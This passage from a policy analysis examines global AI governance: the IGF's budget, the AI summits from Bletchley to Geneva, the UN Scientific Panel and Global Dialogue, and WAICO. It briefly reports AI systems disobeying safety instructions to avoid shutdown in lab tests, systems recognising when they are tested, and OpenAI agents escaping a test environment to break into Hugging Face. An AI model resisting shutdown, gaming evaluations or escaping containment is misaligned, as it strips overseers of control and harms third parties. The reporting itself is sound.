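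The break was less sharp than this argument suggests. Before 2025 the Secretary-General already convened the IGF and appointed its advisory group, and DESA already managed its money. Mueller's group had hoped for an independent IGF, but there was no such independence for the UN to take away. The group makes a stronger case about the future. If the regular budget pays for more of the secretariat, the governments that approve that budget will gain a say over posts and priorities that donors and the advisory group now influence.

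The group objects to parts of the resolution, but it thinks a dialogue among governments inside the IGF could work well, provided that governments then discuss their positions with the other participants. It notes that some governments saw the absorption of the IGF as a step towards enhanced cooperation.

At least one intergovernmental body, the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, described the outcome as favouring a multilateral approach to internet governance. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 91 of the resolution, under which internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder". The same paragraph also reaffirms enhanced cooperation, so both sides can still quote the text in their favour, as they could after Tunis.

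### Money, staff and governments in 2026

The General Assembly made the IGF permanent and promised it appropriate staffing just as it was cutting staff elsewhere in the UN. Negotiations on the UN's 2026 budget ended on 30 December 2025, less than two weeks after the IGF decision. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget largely followed the Secretary-General's plan to cut spending by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent.

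According to heise online's *Internet Governance*, the UN had not decided how much it would contribute to the forum when the resolution passed. Germany offered one million euros, a large sum compared with the $2.42 million that the trust fund received from all donors in 2025. By April 2026, the experts at the DESA meeting expected the regular budget to provide only partial support, with donations still covering most of the cost of staff, premises and activities. In July, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Trust Fund* page still described the secretariat's work as funded by voluntary contributions, and the project document for the next phase was marked "To be provided".

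At the April webinar, Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society called for more predictable funding, but Stanley-Adamson argued that voluntary contributions were one reason for the IGF's past success. Funding is also a concern for local forums. In June 2026 the IGF Support Association, a charity-like body that collects small donations for them, appealed from Nairobi to governments, companies and others to keep giving (IGFSA, 2026).

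The DESA experts advised against creating a new track for the dialogue among governments. They preferred to adapt existing IGF events, such as the high-level sessions and the ministerial-style meetings that host countries organise before the formal opening. Governments would advise on what they needed from the dialogue. The experts cited a 2025 meeting between governments and companies in Norway as a model. Cassa and Esterhuysen warn that an extra slot in the programme will not satisfy the developing countries that asked for a larger role. The agenda for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* set aside half an hour for the subject.

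The advisory group has also begun to reorganize the work done between meetings. CADE's *IGF 2026 preparations begin as MAG approves four policy networks* reports that the group was considering whether to combine policy networks and best practice forums into a single format.

The IGF is now permanent, but it still relies on countries volunteering to host its annual meeting. In February 2026 it had no confirmed host for that year, and Kenya's offer became public only on 16 April, at the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Briefing to Member States* (2026). The DESA experts suggested using the UN's regional headquarters in years when no country volunteers. The first annual meeting since the IGF became permanent is due to be held in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. On 5 December, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Schedule* (2026) listed 359 sessions in 14 rooms.

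## What have the AI summits since Bletchley Park produced?

The hosts of the AI summits have sought negotiated texts, which the IGF's organisers avoid. Governments agreed at least one joint statement at each of the first three summits, but none of the statements is binding.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists three results that usually count as the series' successes: the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul, and an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The list is limited as evidence, partly because Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, which made commitments at Seoul, co-wrote the memo. It also dates from January 2025, so it could not include results from the later summits in Paris and New Delhi.

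### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to discuss frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Before the meeting, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out two main concerns, which were misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate or replace workers, but thought national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with those problems.

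Officials planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 came, including ministers, executives, academics and civil society leaders. UKTN, in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), counted 40 companies and industry bodies on the guest list, half of them headquartered in the United States.

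On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They acknowledged that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They agreed to build shared evidence about the risks and develop policies to match, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. New Zealand joined the declaration nearly a year later.

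The Bletchley Declaration did not require any government to test or license AI models, and its only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024. That probably made it easier for the United States and China to agree to the same text. Their agreement was still an achievement, because no government text from the Seoul or Paris summits has the support of both countries.

On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to discuss testing new models before release. China was not among the governments named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries agreed to develop their own testing and research, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. These commitments were more specific than anything in the declaration, but Britain issued them as a chair's statement.

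Some participants also suggested bolder measures, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it or having governments test models during training. Britain listed eight such topics in its summary and left them for later summits.

The summit's most durable product may be Bengio's report. Britain's science ministry commissioned it, and every country present welcomed it. Academics were to write it, advised by a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, where ministers looked forward to a final version before the Paris summit and resolved to support further reports. Work on the report thus continued between summits, even though the series had no secretariat. The UN's Scientific Panel now has a similar task, with a mandate from the General Assembly.

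Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. Velasco notes in *The AI Summit Series* that people have considered such institutes a result of the summits, although governments announced the first ones before the Bletchley meeting. The meeting could still have prompted those announcements, since a host expecting international press coverage in November has a reason to finish its own announcements by October.

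### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The agenda's goals were now safety, innovation and inclusivity.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments adopted three texts, which are reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science. In the annex, they said they aimed to build an international network to speed up research on AI safety.

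Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. They planned to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would count as severe, for example because it could help non-state groups acquire biological weapons or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. British officials welcomed its participation and gave no reason for its absence. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also not listed.

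The Seoul summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to adopt them, as announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Most of the large American developers joined, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. More had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

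Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would have to define thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and explain how the company would measure those risks and keep them below the thresholds. If a company could not keep the risks that low, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

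That promise is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and takes advice from governments only "as appropriate". A company could therefore set a threshold so high that its models never reached it. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Whether companies have kept the commitments depends on the frameworks they published and what they did afterwards.

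Velasco argues that a forum centred on states, such as the G7, could not have produced the Seoul commitments. This claim seems too strong, because the G7 had already written a code of conduct for AI developers and the US government had obtained its own voluntary commitments. The commitments made in Seoul were new mainly in their geographical range, as they included companies from China and the Gulf.

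### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people took part. The summit's five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was one part of the theme on trust.

Investment was prominent at the Paris summit. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the following few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS. DW reported that President Macron said in his closing speech that he wanted to cut red tape, but also argued that regulation was needed for people to trust AI.

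The summit's main text was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories, including China, France, India and the African Union Commission, called for wider access to AI and warned against concentrated markets. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries on the day. CSIS later reported 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. Late additions probably explain some of the difference, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported 60 signatories "so far".

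Britain, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier, and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration. US officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain's spokesperson, by contrast, said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security.

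The organisers also launched several projects meant to last, including a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and an observatory led by the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use. France, the ITU and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) led a third, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, according to UNEP. These announcements describe the founders' intentions, so judging whether the projects achieved anything requires later evidence.

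The main texts from the first three summits had quite different supporters:

| Text | Who agreed to it | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, later also New Zealand | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on testing | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
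| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Several companies | Zhipu |
| Paris statement | About 60 countries and regional bodies | No | Yes |

### New Delhi, February 2026

India planned its AI Impact Summit for 16 to 20 February 2026 (Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). It was the first in the series outside the richer countries. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the Indian government presented it as a chance for "middle powers" to shape AI without following the largest powers. The other main slogan was "AI sovereignty", broadly a country's control over the AI it relies on.

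The summit was also the first that people could attend without an invitation, and it recorded 600,000 participants. That figure is hard to compare with the 150 at Bletchley, who were few enough to hold a discussion, because most of the 600,000 can only have been visitors or an audience. It reflects India's decision to open the event to the public and doesn't measure how many people had a say in its results.

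Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, welcomed the summit's openness but said that civil society organisations had been kept out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. She also noted that the summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo share her concern and describe the companies as setting much of the tone.

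### Loss of purpose, or a correction?

In just over two years the series moved from an "AI Safety Summit" to an "AI Impact Summit". Velasco, writing shortly before the Paris meeting, thought the broadening was a mistake. Presidents and chief executives can already discuss AI in general at the G7, the G20, Davos and several other meetings, and they can't attend them all. If they come to a summit with five themes, they will give each one little attention. A host that picks new themes also finds it harder to build on the last summit's work, and promises on unrelated subjects pile up until nobody keeps track of them.

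Velasco and colleagues add that no other major forum focuses on the most capable systems. They would let hosts add other subjects, but in a separate track. The core track would consist of countries with significant AI capabilities or relevant regulation, together with the leading companies. A wider group of countries would discuss AI in the public interest.

The case for the later summits' agenda starts with complaints about the first summit. After Bletchley, Britain's national academies called for action on AI's immediate effects on people's lives as well as on longer-term existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Many summit participants had made a similar point, citing election interference, crime and discrimination. Some also noted that developing countries may lack the computing power and other technology to build AI but will still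 feel its effects. Those countries' governments have good reason to care about access and skills, and they have little influence over how an American company tests its models.

The disagreement is partly about whether other forums deal with these wider problems well enough. Britain assumed in 2023 that they did. But most developing countries do not belong to the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe, three of the venues where that work was under way. They were not excluded entirely, because UNESCO, a UN agency with a much wider membership, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics.

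The later hosts answered the complaints about Bletchley by bringing in more countries and subjects such as jobs and energy. They also used the summits to attract investment and promote national industries, which doesn't address those complaints, since a new data centre doesn't help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.

Alanoca and Okolo, who wanted a broader agenda, make a related criticism. They think Paris and New Delhi moved away from governance and safety towards innovation and promoting national AI companies, and that social impact and solidarity were not central at any of the four summits. If they are right, the series gave up much of its original focus without adopting the one that many critics of Bletchley had asked for.

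### Geneva, June 2027

In June 2025, Switzerland offered to host the 2027 summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025), and it prepared its bid with India. By January 2026 it had secured the money, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and only the final decision in New Delhi remained. Planning was further ahead than in early 2025, when Velasco found no public plans for any summit after Paris. No host is yet known for any year after 2028.

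The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government settled on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in August 2026 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the safe and responsible use of AI. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape the programme and recruit senior participants.

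The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government will accept sponsors but says their money will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has stressed different aims to different audiences, all within the summit's broad theme. Announcing the dates at the UN's Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026, he spoke of human rights and said that Switzerland wanted to focus on including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In September he told a business-oriented forum in Bern that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported.

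### How the format differs from NETmundial's

At the AI summits, governments seem to have settled the main texts before most participants arrived. NETmundial's organisers, by contrast, published a draft, took comments on every paragraph and let a mixed group of drafters change the wording in São Paulo.

The clearest evidence comes from Paris. EU governments opened a written vote on the statement on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all had approved it by the following evening. On 7 February the Council's staff circulated the text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025), marked for restricted distribution and "to be adopted" in Paris. They noted only a minor update to the title. A speaker at the summit would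 have had little chance of changing wording that every EU government had already approved.

The evidence for Bletchley is less direct, but 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration on the first day, so they had almost certainly negotiated most of it beforehand.

Britain consulted people outside government through 24 events that it held or supported before the summit, and ministers and officials took questions online. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of these events covers people's opinions on risks, regulation and public services, but doesn't mention a draft declaration for them to comment on. They could influence the government's thinking but could not see whether a particular suggestion had changed the declaration, whereas participants at NETmundial could compare the draft with the final version.

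France came closer to NETmundial's model in one respect. A working group on AI governance brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups for seven months, according to the *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group looked for points of consensus and mapped what AI governance needed. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, from the Indian and French governments, published the statement in their own names, separately from the one that governments signed.

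Companies have made their main promises in separate texts too. At NETmundial, everyone applauded a single statement, which consisted mostly of recommendations to other institutions. At Seoul, governments signed texts about government policy and companies signed one about their own conduct. The Bletchley statement on testing is a partial exception, because it names governments and companies together. The Seoul company text was unusually concrete because each signatory promised something within its power. Civil society groups attended these meetings but signed none of the main texts.

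The AI summits also treat dissent differently from NETmundial, which issued its statement on behalf of the whole meeting despite the objections. An AI summit statement represents only its signatories, so a government that objects can decline to sign. This protects dissenters and makes their refusal easy to see. According to CSIS, the American and British refusals dominated news coverage of the Paris statement.

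The consultations for the Geneva summit will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says they are meant to start discussion before the summit, but its August 2026 announcement does not mention a plan to publish a draft text for comment.

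## What can the UN's AI bodies do, and what stronger ones have been proposed?

Neither of the UN's two AI bodies can make rules. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. The Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss policy. Some people want a permanent body that could do more, such as inspect data centres or test new models.

### How the two bodies came about

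In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact that September, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025.

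The consensus did not last. The UN launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting on 25 September. The day before, the United States had opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance at a Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the General Assembly had to vote on the Panel's membership. A United Nations account of the meeting records 117 votes in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. A US diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

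### What the Panel may do

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General invites applications and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in about five weeks. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The United States and China have two members each. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so if appointed.

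The UN General Assembly required the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and allowed the Panel to add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The Panel synthesises existing research and has no power to test models or demand information from companies. It presents its report at the Dialogue and can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

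Neither body has a budget of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public. In its first report, the Panel thanks four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

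### The first report, and why it makes no recommendations

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). By then it had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

The members found that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or control them. They cited a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. They also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act towards a goal with little supervision, would follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had disobeyed safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

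Much of the report is about inequality between countries. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and concluded that people rarely measure whether these work. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they may get it wrong if they act now but may be too late if they wait for good evidence.

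The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said at the UN launch briefing that the need for 40 people to agree had pulled the text towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, the members who worry most about AI probably think the report understates the danger.

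A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. The US government had just allowed two Anthropic models back onto the market after forcing their withdrawal. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa argued that a report without recommendations was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, works under a similar rule.

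Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on another body making the decisions. Ressa told the reporters that the prescribing would happen the following week, when governments met at the Dialogue in Geneva, but the Dialogue adopted no recommendations either.

The Panel came closest to giving advice in a passage on where AI developers, governments and scientists should talk. It described the existing venues, including the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and said a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for continuous discussion. This is mild support for standing forums, and it carries less weight than it would from an outside group because the UN appointed the Panel's experts.

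The thematic briefs let the Panel react faster than an annual report would. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published an account of the incident as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

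### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The programme covered AI's opportunities, the gaps between countries, safety, and human rights.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 from over 170. On CADE's figures, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, but far more countries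 took part than have signed any AI summit's statement.

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose submissions gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, and the White House adviser who spoke for it emphasised adoption and economic growth.

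The meeting ended without an agreed text, as the Assembly had intended. It had asked the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, only for a summary. In it they identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
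- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

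Few governments would object to any of these four areas, and none commits anyone to a particular action. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, had asked the Dialogue for financing and measurable progress, but the areas include no sums of money or targets.

### How the Dialogue differs from the IGF

Neither the Dialogue nor the IGF can bind anyone, but their written mandates differ in several ways.

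| Provision | Global Dialogue, with paragraphs of resolution 79/325 | IGF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Discuss cooperation on non-military AI and share good practice (4) | Discuss public policy on the internet |
| Recommendations | None provided for, but governments are to seek "common understandings" in 2027 (8) | Allowed "where appropriate", with no procedure for adopting them |
| Annual meeting | Up to two days, alongside another UN event, in Geneva and New York alternately (5) | Five days in 2026, in a country that volunteers |
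| Who plans it | Two co-chairs, whom the Assembly's president appoints for each meeting (7) | An advisory group of 40 from government and outside it |
| Governments | A high-level segment of their own (5) | A dialogue among governments, still to be designed |
| Published record | The co-chairs' summary (7) | The chair's summary and thematic "messages" |
| Scientific advice | The Panel's annual report (1, 5) | None |
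| Money | Existing UN resources and donations (10, 11) | Mostly donations |
| Duration | Annual, with its future open to review in 2027 (5, 12) | Permanent |

The most important difference from the IGF is in paragraph 8, which requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will go to the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact. The IGF's mandate has no similar provision. If the consultations succeed, the UN will have an agreed text on AI governance after two meetings, while the IGF has met for twenty years without negotiating one.

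Only governments will approve the text, although the co-chairs must take other groups' contributions into account. The Dialogue thus combines a multistakeholder meeting with a multilateral negotiation. Given the split in the submissions, the text may well give more space to capacity-building and less to safety than it would if companies and campaigners helped to approve it.

The Assembly gave the Dialogue no equivalent of the working groups and national forums that keep the IGF active between its annual meetings. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's follow-up session in Geneva wanted to know more about how the Dialogue's agenda and written inputs were developed.

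### Will the Dialogue meet only once more?

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which unnamed participants said that the Panel had a three-year remit but that the Dialogue's mandate covered only one more meeting. The resolution only partly supports this claim.

The Assembly decided in paragraph 5 to convene the Dialogue "annually", without setting an end date. But it made arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, and under paragraph 12 it "may" decide at the review of the Compact whether both bodies' terms of reference continue.

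The mandate does not expire after New York, but nobody has arranged a third meeting. It is unclear what would happen if the review ended without a decision. Supporters could point to the word "annually" and ask for a meeting in 2028, while opponents could reply that continuing required the Assembly's approval, which it had not given.

The contrast with the Panel is also weaker than the participants suggested. The three years are the Panel members' term of office, which ends on 11 February 2029. Paragraph 12 applies to the Panel too, so governments could change its task, or decide against continuing it, well before then. The United Nations therefore slightly overstates the Panel's permanence when it calls it a "standing" mechanism. The IGF had five years to prove itself before its first renewal, while the Dialogue will have had two meetings totalling four days.

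### A UN office for AI

One of the more modest proposals is an office to coordinate the UN's own work on AI. The advisory body's 2024 report recommended a small unit in the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General, but Resolution 79/325 does not create it.

The case for an AI office is mainly practical. Four bodies share the Dialogue's secretariat: the Secretary-General's executive office, the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. A single office could keep track of what governments had said from one year to the next, and a small foreign ministry would know whom to call. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor, without creating new frameworks, and an AI office would suit that role.

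The UN's budget is one argument against a new office. The organisation is cutting posts, and member states often pay their contributions late or only in part. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also does some of the job already, since it coordinates the Panel's secretariat and helps run the Dialogue. Giving it more staff might achieve as much as opening another office. A new office with no authority over governments or companies would also not help people who want someone to check what AI developers are doing.

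### An atomic energy agency for AI

A more ambitious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres as Secretary-General called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The advisory body had considered an agency that could monitor and enforce, but left the idea for later in case the risks became more serious.

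The comparison with the IAEA has some merit because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power. Only a few companies can afford it, and a small number of countries control the supply of chips. Inspectors could in principle count chips and visit large data centres, much as IAEA inspectors visit uranium enrichment plants. An AI agency might also appeal to developing countries because, like the IAEA, it could offer them help with the technology in return for accepting its checks.

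The comparison with nuclear inspection stops holding once someone has trained a model. A model is a file that anyone can copy after its developer publishes it, so no inspector could recover every copy. AI testers also have no measure of danger as reliable as identifying and weighing nuclear material, and the Panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. An agency might therefore be able to monitor who trains the largest models, but controlling what people do with them afterwards would be much harder.

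Politics may be a bigger obstacle to an IAEA-style agency for AI than technology. Both the United States and the Soviet Union were founding members of the IAEA, but in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agency without access to American data centres would miss most of what it was meant to inspect.

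### Independent testing and a one-year deadline

An international body could test models without having an inspectorate's full powers. The Al Jazeera reporter had this kind of body in mind in July. Most governments cannot assess these models themselves and have to rely on the developer or a few national institutes. The main attraction of a shared body is that it could give them all the same results.

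A body that tested AI models would first have to obtain them, which would require cooperation from companies or the governments that regulate them. Companies would worry about their trade secrets. The body would also have to use testing methods that the Panel considers underdeveloped, so a favourable result could reassure governments more than it should. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a discussion favoured a wider "ecosystem" of independent evaluators. This would avoid relying on one institution's judgement, but governments would have to decide which evaluators to believe.

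On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI's risks within a year, with independent testing and credible, independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he warned oversight was necessary for humanity to keep control of AI.

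The deadline would put pressure on governments. It falls soon after the review of the Compact is due to begin, so governments could negotiate both together. Sharing incident reports is probably the easiest part to agree on. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States and China have already made their own narrow deal on AI incidents.

But Guterres did not settle what form the oversight should take, and he will not be in office to press for it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after ten years, and consider the choice of his successor critical to the UN's work on AI. The successor could drop the deadline, which no government has a duty to meet.

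The Barbados meeting issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. These pools would need funding, but the United States would not have to consent to inspections.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

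China has gone furthest towards creating a new permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its reports are a good guide to how the Chinese government wants people to see WAICO.

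The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. That gives WAICO a firmer basis than the Global Dialogue, since the General Assembly can't end WAICO at a review. WAICO is also multilateral, with governments as its members, and the reports of the signing mention no role for companies or civil society.

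President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. The Dialogue's submissions showed that developing countries have reason to want such a body, and China can offer them technology as well as a seat in the organization. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say.

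WAICO is far from providing one. Its 29 founders are about 15 per cent of the UN's membership. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They saw the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing AI models openly than through diplomacy. The discussion took place a week after the signing, which was too early to judge what the organisation will do.

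Several participants also feared that WAICO would help divide the world into two camps. The other camp would form around Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the camps are not yet exclusive.

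## What makes the result of either kind of meeting legitimate?

Neither NETmundial nor the UN's forums could force anyone to do anything, so their results matter only to people who accept them. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) defines legitimacy by the obligation people feel to follow a government's policies even when those policies hurt their interests and they could safely ignore them. The more a policy threatens things people care about, the stronger the justification it needs. A forum that only hosts discussions therefore needs far less legitimacy than an agency that could close a data centre.

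### Three kinds of legitimacy

Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy, or "government by the people", when they reflect what the governed want because the governed take part in making them or choose those who do. A government earns output legitimacy, or "government for the people", by solving its people's common problems.

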